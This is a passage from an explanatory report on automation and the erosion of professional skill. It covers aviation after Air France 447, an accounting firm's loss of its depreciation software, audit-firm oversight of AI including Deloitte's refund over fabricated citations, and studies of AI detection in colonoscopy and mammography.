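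The kind of practice matters too. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes switched off the autopilot and followed the flight director by hand, but Casner and colleagues think this is probably not enough even to keep instrument scanning sharp. Flying this way also leaves navigation to the computer. A rule that only required more hours of hand flying could therefore leave the weakest skills unpractised. Casner and colleagues recommend practising navigation and fault diagnosis, possibly on ordinary computers, which earlier research suggests can maintain such skills.

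Periodic checks also have limits. The captain of flight 447 had completed recurrent training and a check less than six weeks before the accident, and had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–09 training season. He still did not identify the stall, although the emergency was already well advanced when he returned to the cockpit. French authorities also sent inspectors on flights, but on only about 80 of Air France's 350,000 flights a year. The BEA noted that crews knew what inspectors expected and generally behaved accordingly.

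A convincing test would assign pilots at random to different kinds of practice and, perhaps a year later, have them handle a failure none had rehearsed. It should measure both whether they notice a navigation error while the automation is on and whether they can fly once it is off.

### The safety record and flights with fewer pilots

Highly automated systems have made air travel significantly safer overall, even though pilots have lost skill. Elish acknowledges the safety gain while criticizing how the industry assigns blame. As with the invented accountancy firm's software, automation can prevent more accidents than weaker skills cause. But a good safety record can hide a weak safeguard, as it did when crews survived the earlier airspeed failures without using the procedure that was supposed to protect them.

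Manufacturers and regulators are now considering whether automation could replace one of the two pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on two proposals. In *extended minimum-crew operations*, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise. In *single-pilot operations*, the aircraft would have only one pilot throughout the flight. Both would have to be as safe as today's two-pilot flights.

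The project's *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) covered both proposals. Safety equal to that of a two-pilot crew "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, according to a passage on one-pilot crews quoted in AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). This does not establish how much more dangerous a lone pilot would be. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists fatigue, sudden illness and the loss of cross-checking between pilots among the risks. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, argues that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot. Its members' jobs are at stake, but it and the regulator's own research agree that proof of equal safety is lacking.

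Flight 447 partly supports both sides of the argument about cross-checking. The second copilot noticed the climb within seconds and asked for a descent, and the BEA judged his corrections imprecise but sufficient for the short term. But his colleague did not follow them for long enough, so having two people in the cockpit did not save the aircraft. Casner's pilots flew beside a copilot who had been told not to help, so their results roughly indicate how much one person can miss when the automation is off.

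EASA has moved its target for reduced-crew flying from 2027 to 2030, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. In the meantime, it plans to study "smart cockpit" technology that would reduce pilots' workload, monitor their alertness and help them make decisions.

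## Accountants who lost their automated software

In 2015 a Finnish accounting firm permanently gave up one of its automated systems, whereas Casner's pilots had flown without their automation for a single simulator session. The firm's accountants had to keep producing the same reports without the system. Two papers by Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues cover the case. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) first described it, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023) added more interviews and a model of how the accountants' skills had faded.

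The firm, which the researchers call AccComp, has nearly 1,000 employees. One of its units does accounting for other companies, including energy companies with a lot of equipment. The researchers arrived in November 2016 to ask about automation in general. Three experienced accountants unexpectedly said they were struggling with work that software used to do, so the researchers made that their subject. By 2020 they had held 25 interviews with 16 people: 13 at AccComp, two at the company that made the software and one at the national association of accounting firms. They sorted the transcripts into themes and checked their interpretation with the people most affected.

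### What the software did

When a company buys a machine or a building, its accountants spread the cost over several years, a practice called depreciation. In Finland, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the depreciation it reports for tax, and someone has to track the difference. A hypothetical company that writes off €20,000 a year in its accounts but €12,000 for tax would have a €40,000 difference to explain after five years. If nobody adjusts for such differences, the books stop matching and the cause is hard to trace. The law and the tax office give little practical guidance, so accountants learn the work mainly by doing it.

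AccComp's software, called FAMSyst in the later paper, did most of this automatically. An accountant entered the price of each asset and a depreciation method. FAMSyst then calculated the depreciation, allocated the differences and produced a report laid out like the official tax form. It also supplied explanations of items the tax office might question, and accountants could press a key to see how it had processed an item. The maker updated the program when tax law changed. The two papers give different lengths for AccComp's use of it, more than a decade in the first and seven years, from 2008 to 2015, in the second.

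Managers then replaced it with a general accounting system because they wanted one standard platform for the whole company. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do the calculations in Excel.

### What the accountants no longer knew

Most seriously, the accountants did not know that one of the tasks existed. FAMSyst had always allocated the depreciation differences, and after the switch nobody did. One accountant recalled that the people planning the new system had left out a "luxury feature" without realising that it was the allocation function. The accountants could not warn them because they didn't know what to ask for. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets did not match.

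The accountants also had trouble calculating depreciation by hand, finding the right figures for the tax forms and judging whether a figure was correct. The head of the unit, who knew the work well, asked one of them where some numbers in a tax report came from. The accountant said they came from the FAMSyst report.

Some of this was never-skilling. According to the first paper, one accountant had not done fixed-asset work before the software arrived, so she had no manual skill to lose. But she appears to be the accountant called Amy in the later paper, which describes her as having significant experience with standard cases, though not with difficult ones. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues count only four employees who experienced skill erosion first-hand, and she seems to be one of them.

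AccComp recovered with help from the software's maker, whose consultants reconstructed the missing differences and produced correct tax reports. According to one accountant, this saved AccComp from penalties. The staff could still open old client records in FAMSyst, and they worked out its rules by comparing its results with their own calculations. They also studied tax law, solved example cases in workshops and wrote manuals for future use. Managers made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving, although the evidence for this, too, comes from interviews and not from a test. AccComp later automated some of the repetitive steps again.

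AccComp's loss could be reversed in about two years, which makes it less alarming than a permanent one. But AccComp could hire people who still understood the work, and it had years of correct answers to study. A firm whose supplier had closed would have found recovery much harder.

### How reliance led to more reliance

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a causal-loop model, a diagram in which arrows show how one thing raises or lowers another. They adapted a standard pattern called "shifting the burden", in which a quick fix relieves a problem but weakens the lasting solution. For example, someone who drinks coffee to get through the day may put off fixing their sleep.

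The burden at AccComp was a slow, difficult task, and there were two ways to relieve it. Accountants could do the work attentively, which builds skill and eventually makes the task easier. They could also hand it to the software, which made it easier immediately. The second way undermined the first in five steps:

1. The accountants relied on FAMSyst, and it worked.
2. They became complacent, which means they assumed all was well without checking.
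3. They paid less attention to the work. They stopped following how the software reached its figures (*activity awareness*), stopped keeping up with tax rules (*competence maintenance*) and stopped examining the reports (*output assessment*).
4. Their skills faded or never developed.
5. The task would now have been harder without the software, so they depended on it more.

The third step is the best documented. One accountant, Amy, said she often tuned out during internal training because the software already took account of the new rules. Another, Mary, copied FAMSyst's explanations into her replies to the tax agency. Accountants submitted reports without examining them, though they were legally responsible for the contents. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues note that in extreme cases, an accountant can go to prison for misconduct in tax reporting.

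Managers were part of a second loop. Relying on the software saved time and improved the unit's performance, so they saw no reason to insist that staff keep up their skills. AccComp had appointed one "key user" to attend outside training and pass on the knowledge. It only encouraged the others to attend, and never tested what they knew. The key user disliked the decision to drop FAMSyst and left soon after, taking much of the remaining expertise.

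The model has no numbers, so it cannot predict how quickly skills fade. The link from step 5 back to step 1 is also weaker than the diagram suggests. While the software ran, the task felt easy no matter how little the accountants knew, so falling skill gave them no new reason to rely on it. The interviews support the claim that reliance led to inattention better than the claim that the process sped up over time.

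### Why neither accountants nor managers noticed

Before FAMSyst, accountants regularly had to answer questions from tax officials about errors and unclear entries. The software removed most of those errors, and the questions nearly stopped. This reflected the software's performance rather than the accountants', but everyone took it as a sign that things were going well. Sue, one of the accountants, said "there was no danger" because the system worked.

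Doctors who read ECGs sometimes come across wrong computer diagnoses, but AccComp's accountants almost never found a mistake, so checking brought them no visible benefit. Managers also saw little reason to pay for the extra training that Bainbridge recommended for such reliable systems. They could measure the hours saved, but the harm would appear only if the software went away.

The explanation feature did not prevent any of this. The accountants rarely used it, and their team leader later said they should have used it more. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that it may even have increased reliance, because people felt reassured that they could look up an explanation if they needed one. The feature did little good at AccComp without a rule or habit that made people use it, although designers often propose explanations as a safeguard for AI.

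### How far the case supports the argument

AccComp is strong evidence that professionals can be responsible for work they no longer understand. It is weaker evidence about how often they catch software errors, because the interviewees remembered FAMSyst as practically error-free. Accountants who submit reports unread would presumably miss a wrong one, but no one tested this by planting one. The errors that did occur came from the accountants' own work after the switch, and outsiders noticed them.

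The researchers also had no test scores from before or after, and no similar firm that had kept its software for comparison. Some of the difficulty came from the new system and the loss of the key user, and would have troubled skilled accountants too. The accountants wanted automation back, which gave them a reason to stress how hard the manual work was. In the 2017 follow-up interviews, the researchers avoided the term "skill erosion" unless the interviewee raised it. But in their 2020 question list, they asked why FAMSyst had caused a decrease in ability, which assumes that it had. They later showed the model to four practitioners at two other accounting companies, who found it convincing, which makes the model plausible but does not test it.

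Earlier research is divided on whether software erodes professionals' skills. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite studies in which auditors who had used decision aids for years knew less about their field, but also one that found no deskilling from company-wide planning software. Another study found that workers came to know less about the task but more about the system.

FAMSyst also followed fixed rules, and its maker could explain every step of the task. A language model can produce a made-up figure or source that looks right. Users who often encounter such errors may stay more alert than AccComp's accountants did, but the errors may also be harder to spot.

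### What audit firms measure

Auditors increasingly use software to check companies' accounts. Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025) reports that KPMG's system scores millions of transactions to find unusual ones, and that Deloitte uses AI to help review board minutes and contracts. The UK regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), examined how the six largest firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) approve and monitor such tools.

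The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found that all six firms tested tools before using them in audits, but none formally measured whether the tools made audits better or worse. The firms that monitored tools mostly counted how many teams used the popular ones, typically to manage licences. One firm compared usage with a target, but usage figures don't measure whether auditors still catch errors.

The review covered procedures, not the quality of actual audits, so it is not evidence of harm. Its information dates from 2024, when the firms used generative AI only for aids such as chatbots. The firms also said they were developing better monitoring. Even good monitoring of audit quality could miss a loss of skill, since AccComp's reports were excellent until the day it switched systems. Firms would also need to test their auditors with planted errors.

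In March 2026 the regulator issued guidance on generative AI and *agentic* AI, which carries out a series of steps with some independence. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) mentions the erosion of human expertise as a risk to the organisation but covers only risks to the quality of individual audits. That division is hard to defend, because the guidance relies on human reviewers to protect quality. According to a summary by the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), reviewers must be sceptical, alert to automation bias, and competent enough to identify deficiencies. If expertise erodes, fewer reviewers will meet that standard.

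A commentator quoted by the accountants' institute ICAEW made a similar complaint. He welcomed the discussion of automation bias but was disappointed that it took up only one paragraph, on page 35, and he worried about the long-term effect on professional judgement. ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* points out that the firms and individuals who sign audits remain as accountable as before. In June 2026, UK accountancy bodies put a draft statement on the ethical use of AI out for consultation, according to ACCA's *AI-related risks in audit*.

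### Deloitte's refund to the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte for A$440,000 to review the computer system behind its rules for welfare recipients. This was consulting, not an audit of accounts, but the department was paying for independent assurance from a firm known for auditing.

Deloitte's July 2025 report cited two books and an article that do not exist. It also contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment, Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune. Chris Rudge, a welfare researcher at the University of Sydney, spotted the false references. "I know my colleagues’ work," he told the press, according to Accounting Times' *Partner responsible for Deloitte AI bungle reportedly leaving the firm* (2025).

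In a letter that the Department of Finance later released, Deloitte said staff had used generative AI near the end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Deloitte said it had trained the staff to check AI output against the sources, and that a review had corrected some errors but missed others. The letter does not include enough information to calculate the share of errors the review caught.

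Haste, misplaced trust or inadequate review are more likely causes of these errors than skill erosion. Rudge's expertise let him recognise the false titles at once, but a junior employee with a library catalogue could have found that the books did not exist. Lawyers who submit fabricated citations to courts make much the same mistake.

DEWR had agreed to the use of AI for analysing computer code. In September it complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused the citation errors, although Deloitte had told the finance department that it had. DEWR demanded the final instalment back, and Deloitte repaid A$97,587, about 22% of the contract. Deloitte corrected the report and maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. The corrected version also contained errors, and DEWR replaced it in February 2026, according to the web page for DEWR's *Targeted Compliance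 Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

Deloitte (2025) apologised in October. Its Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, accepted responsibility and wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". In December the partner in charge was reportedly retiring. HRD's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company* reports that Deloitte had promised disciplinary measures and that the finance department might seek further repayment. A partner who runs a project has the authority to order reference checks, so this is not an obvious moral crumple zone. But Deloitte's letters do not identify who used the tools or who reviewed their output, so outsiders cannot tell whether the right person was blamed.

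## AI detection in colonoscopy and mammography

Doctors who perform colonoscopies have a standard measure of how much they find that predates AI, whereas the audit firms had no formal measure of AI's effect. Researchers can therefore track what the same doctors find without AI as the software comes into use. Three studies have done this, with different results. The best evidence from breast screening instead concerns how radiologists respond to wrong advice and how many cancers a whole programme finds.

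### How the software marks a polyp

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the tube. The endoscopist looks for polyps, which are growths on the lining, and especially for *adenomas*, the polyps that can turn into cancer. Removing adenomas prevents some cancers.

Detection software analyses the video during a colonoscopy and draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp, and some systems also make a sound. The endoscopist then decides whether the box contains a real polyp. If the software marks normal tissue, the endoscopist can see the error and dismiss it. If it leaves a polyp unmarked, the endoscopist will catch it only by searching the rest of the picture. The software also cannot mark a polyp that a fold hides from the camera. Overseeing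 this software therefore depends largely on being able to find polyps without help.

The usual measure of an endoscopist's ability to find adenomas is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The rate does not show how often an endoscopist misses patients with adenomas, because nobody knows how many such patients there were. It also depends on the patients and is much higher in people over 60.

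The software may also change what the adenoma detection rate measures. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, argue that the rate probably predicts cancer because it reflects how thoroughly the doctor inspects the bowel. Software that picks out tiny adenomas already in view can raise the rate without making the inspection more thorough.

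In trials, AI software raises the share of colonoscopy patients in whom endoscopists find adenomas. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which the share was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. Results in everyday practice are less consistent. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried a system for three months, found no significant difference (40.1% with AI, 41.8% without) and did not keep it. Maas, Rath and colleagues (2024), in *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, also found no significant gain in a randomised trial with experienced endoscopists.

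The American Gastroenterological Association has declined to recommend for or against the software because no one knows whether it reduces cancer or deaths. According to UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, an earlier draft favoured using it, but the association changed its position after heavy public comment.

### The fall in detection in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that were taking part in a larger trial of AI. The centres installed the software in late 2021, and it then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The main analysis compared 795 colonoscopies from roughly the three months before installation with 648 done without AI in the three months after. It excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each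 centre after installation to give staff time to get used to the system. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had between 8 and 39 years of experience.

The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. The rate fell at every centre, but the size of the fall varied widely between centres.

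| Centre | Before AI | After AI, on days without it | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The endoscopists found as many advanced adenomas as before (0.062 per colonoscopy, then 0.063) and slightly more cancers (six, then eight). This suggests that any extra misses were mostly less dangerous adenomas, although the numbers are too small to rule out a moderate decline in serious findings.

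Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to the software become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the software was on. This mechanism is plausible, but the experiment does not show that the habit continues once the software is off.

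If the fall was real, it was more likely a lapse of attention than a loss of skill. The 19 endoscopists had each done at least 2,000 colonoscopies before the study, and they averaged about 39 AI-assisted ones each in the period counted. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months, so their performance is unlikely to have drifted for reasons unrelated to AI. The same reasoning makes it unlikely that a few months of using AI erased those skills. A lapse of attention harms patients just as much, but a reminder or a change in routine might correct it, whereas a lost skill needs retraining.

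### Other reasons the rate could have fallen

The patients may have changed. On 1 January 2022, soon after the software arrived, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme for most of the year. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of eligible colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The second group of unaided patients was slightly younger (a median of 59, down from 62) and included more men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

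A difference between the two groups of patients could explain the whole fall in the detection rate. Suppose that 40% of the first group had an adenoma and the endoscopists found one in 71% of those patients, which gives the observed rate of 28.4%. The rate would then fall to 22.4% if the endoscopists found one in only 56% of such patients, or if they performed as well as before but only about 32% of the second group had an adenoma.

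The results from the AI days fit both explanations. With the software on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered every rate, or the endoscopists may have been searching less carefully on all days, with the software making up part of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the second explanation. They add that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison groups may already have become worse at working without it.

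The two centres with the highest starting rates had the largest falls, and UCSF CODEX concluded that the best performers declined most. This may be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Regression could also explain why the five female endoscopists, who fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, ended at the same rate as the 14 men, who fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. But it explains the uneven pattern better than the overall fall, since nobody chose these four centres for their high starting rates.

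The study also had no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, so it cannot show whether they hurried. Zhou adds that the paper does not make clear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to days without AI. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials.

In one of those letters, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that endoscopists may practise spotting polyps less because they are paying more attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole lining or judging which polyps matter. They call this *skill reallocation* and consider it safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the software fails. The Polish data give little support to the idea that patients benefited from such a shift, since detection on AI days was no better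 than before. But the study did not measure how much of the lining the endoscopists exposed.

### Three years in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre had put detection software in half its examination rooms, so endoscopists worked both with and without it throughout. The researchers analysed 4,712 patients, half of them examined with AI, in pairs matched on recorded characteristics. The study included 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), and excluded examinations by novices.

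Okumura and colleagues used *cumulative summation*, which keeps a running total that moves one way when the endoscopist finds an adenoma and the other way when they don't, so a lasting change in performance appears as a bend in the plotted line. In examinations without AI, endoscopists who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved over the three years, while the others stayed about the same.

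This is reassuring about the long term, but the study had no group of endoscopists who never used the software, so skill gained through three years of ordinary experience may have hidden some harm from it. A three-year trend could also mask a dip in the first three months, like the one in Poland. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, points out that the research team included developers of the software. It also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, which is wrong, since all 19 endoscopists in the Polish study were veterans.

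More worryingly, Henry and East found that high-grade adenomas, which are closer to becoming cancer, made up 4.6% of findings without AI and 3.0% with it in the Japanese data. Invasive cancers made up 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it. Henry and East suggest that the software may distract endoscopists with trivial polyps while they overlook dangerous ones.

*Reply to Henry and East* (Okumura and colleagues, 2026) gives raw counts that make the difference look smaller. Among 2,356 patients in each group, endoscopists found 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it. These counts are about 3.4% and 3.1% of patients, so the published percentages seem to be shares of all the lesions found. If so, finding more small polyps with AI would lower the percentage of serious ones even if their number stayed the same. Endoscopists still found more cancers without AI (31) than with it (16). Okumura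 and colleagues reply that these cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across and would be hard to overlook, so the two groups probably differed in some way that the matching did not capture. That is plausible, but it would also mean that the matching was imperfect, which would weaken the study's other comparisons between the two groups.

### Taking the software away in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at three Norwegian clinics in which each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The 13 endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Seven were inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found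 at least one polyp that looked 5 millimetres or larger, which Norway's national register already collects.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced endoscopists found more with the software on, but after Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between endoscopists, the group's first and last phases were almost identical (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). Their unadjusted rate of 36.3% in the last phase looks as if they had kept part of the gain because the three of the seven who had started with lower rates did only 56 colonoscopies between them in that phase. The other four went from 37.5% to 38.8%. The experienced group did not change significantly in any phase.

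The trial did enough colonoscopies to have about a 90% chance of detecting a fall of six percentage points, as in the Polish study, among experienced endoscopists, but only about a 60% chance among inexperienced ones. These estimates use the standard formula for comparing two percentages, and they are slightly too high because the formula treats every colonoscopy as independent, when each endoscopist did many. The planned sample of 688 colonoscopies per phase at each level of experience was meant to give an 80% chance of detecting a change from 30% to 35%, but the same formula requires about twice as many.

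The outcome measure is a bigger obstacle to comparison. The Polish endoscopists' extra misses, if they were real, seem to have been mostly less advanced adenomas, and many adenomas are smaller than 5 millimetres. A Norwegian endoscopist could have become careless about tiny polyps without affecting the trial's result. The trial is better evidence that the software did no lasting harm to the detection of larger polyps, which matter more to patients.

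### What the three studies support together

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all with over 2,000 colonoscopies | 53, no novices | 7 inexperienced, 6 experienced |
| Unaided colonoscopies | 795 before AI, 648 after | 2,356, all after AI | 1,753 before AI, 1,521 after |
| Where AI was during the later unaided work | On other days | In other rooms | Gone |
| Period | 6 months | 3 years | About 3½ years |
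| Measure | Adenoma detection rate | Trend in adenoma detection rate | Patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline | 29.7% before, 30.0% after |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. One of the colleagues, Yuichi Mori, worked on both studies. Endoscopists who use AI in some examinations may search less carefully in the others, then recover once the AI is removed. This would fit a lapse of attention. But the Japanese endoscopists also moved between rooms with and without AI, and their unaided detection did not decline. All three results can be reconciled only if the effect also fades as people get used to switching, or if the Japanese centre differs in some other way.

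Together, the studies give little reason to believe that using detection software for a few months or years permanently damages an experienced endoscopist's ability to find polyps. They don't rule out a temporary drop in detection on days without the software, but only the Polish study found one, and it is also the study in which the mix of patients is most likely to have changed. None of the studies lasted long enough to show whether skills erode over ten or twenty years.

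All three studies also tested endoscopists with the software off, although most of its errors will matter when it is on. An endoscopist who searches well alone may still stop searching when the software draws a box in one corner of the screen, and miss an unmarked polyp in another. To measure how often endoscopists catch polyps the software misses, researchers could show them recorded examinations with known polyps and remove some of the boxes. They could also randomly assign endoscopists to a year with or without AI before the test, which would separate the effect of the software from changes in the patients.

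Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals regularly schedule work or simulation with the software off, and report detection with and without AI separately. Separate reporting would take little extra work, because hospitals already collect the numbers, and it would show a fall in unaided detection that a combined average could hide.

### Endoscopists who learn with AI

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of endoscopists who had trained with and without the software, and reported better quality measures for those who had trained with it. This is early evidence against the concern that trainees could be at more risk than veterans because they might never learn to search a bowel without the software's boxes. The boxes may teach beginners to recognize flat, pale adenomas.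 But the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, so a couple of talented people in one group could have produced the difference.

*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that trainees detect more adenomas while the software is on. It identifies how the software affects their later unaided work as the priority for research, so researchers have barely tested the possibility of never-skilling, in which trainees who rely on the software never learn to detect adenomas well without it.

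### Older mammography software in the United States

Radiologists have used detection software on mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, for much longer than endoscopists have used it on video. The older programs, called *computer-aided detection*, marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to look at again. The FDA approved the first one in 1998, and Medicare began paying extra for the use of such programs a few years later. By 2008 American radiologists used them on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

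The large studies of detection software for mammography came after it was widespread. Fenton and colleagues (2007) compared American facilities before and after they adopted the software. Radiologists called back more healthy women and ordered about 20% more biopsies, without a significant increase in the share of cancers they found. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared more than 600,000 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read with or without the software. The radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way.

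The software became routine because insurers paid for it and early studies looked promising, so its wide use was not evidence that it helped. Radiologists had to look at every mark, and most were false alarms. Neither study tested whether radiologists had become worse at reading mammograms without the software.

### How wrong advice affects radiologists

Modern AI is much more accurate than the older programs, which gives radiologists a better reason to trust it and may make its remaining errors harder to catch. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Each radiologist read 50 mammograms, saw a category suggested by a supposed AI system, and then assigned one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images and deciding what to do next. The researchers made the suggestions correct for the first 10 mammograms, which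 let the radiologists get used to trusting the system, and deliberately wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three experience groups did about equally well when the AI's advice was good, so a hospital that looked only at routine results could think them interchangeable. When the advice was wrong, the less experienced groups did worse, but even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, got more than half of the categories wrong. The experiment tested 27 radiologists in a single sitting, so the result is evidence of automation bias and not of skill erosion. But it suggests that people who never build up that experience would be weaker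 reviewers.

The table overstates the harm from wrong advice. The radiologists read no mammograms without a suggestion, so part of the 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists must come from correct suggestions helping them. An answer also counted as wrong if it was one category off, which does not always change the patient's care. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also far higher than a clinic would tolerate from a real system. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggested showing readers how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions.

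AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes a smaller experiment in which Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues had 10 readers interpret the same mammograms twice, first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. The 60 mammograms they analysed included 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark. The typical reader found 71% of those cancers when working alone and 39% when using the AI.

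False alarms did not mislead readers in the same way. On 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. Readers could inspect a wrong mark and reject it, but they had no mark to check when the AI missed a cancer. Eye-tracking showed that they looked slightly less at the cancers the AI had missed, with 0.44 fixations a second compared with 0.47. That difference is too small to explain much of the fall. Readers may have looked at the right place and then been reassured by the absence of a mark.

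There is also some evidence that merely expecting AI support can impair performance. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers became significantly worse at detecting cancers when they expected AI support.

### The Swedish screening trial

The largest trial of AI in breast screening had good results, although these experiments make AI look dangerous. In 2021 and 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women in Sweden's national programme to standard or AI-supported reading. In standard reading, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported reading, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* (2026), one radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored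 10. The radiologists could also see the software's marks.

Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and did 44% less reading. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, reported that an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women had found the same false-alarm rate, 1.5%, in both groups.

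Researchers judge whether a screening programme misses fewer cancers by counting *interval cancers*, because finding more cancers does not prove that it misses fewer. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The result narrowly met the standard the researchers had set in advance for accepting AI, which was to rule out an increase of more than 20%. AusDoc's headline that AI cut interval cancers by 12% overstates the result, which is also compatible with a rise of up to 18%.

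Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Researchers calculate it by dividing the cancers found at screening by those cancers plus the interval cancers, so it rises if screening finds more cancers or if there are fewer interval cancers. Here, most of the rise came from extra cancers found at screening, about 1.4 per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers may have been dangerous ones caught years early. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused illness, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or such overdiagnosis.

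Other programmes have reported higher detection with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI and 7.0 without it in Denmark, and 6.7 compared with 5.7 in a German study of 463,094 women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that in another prospective trial, ScreenTrustCAD, a radiologist working with AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone did about as well as two.

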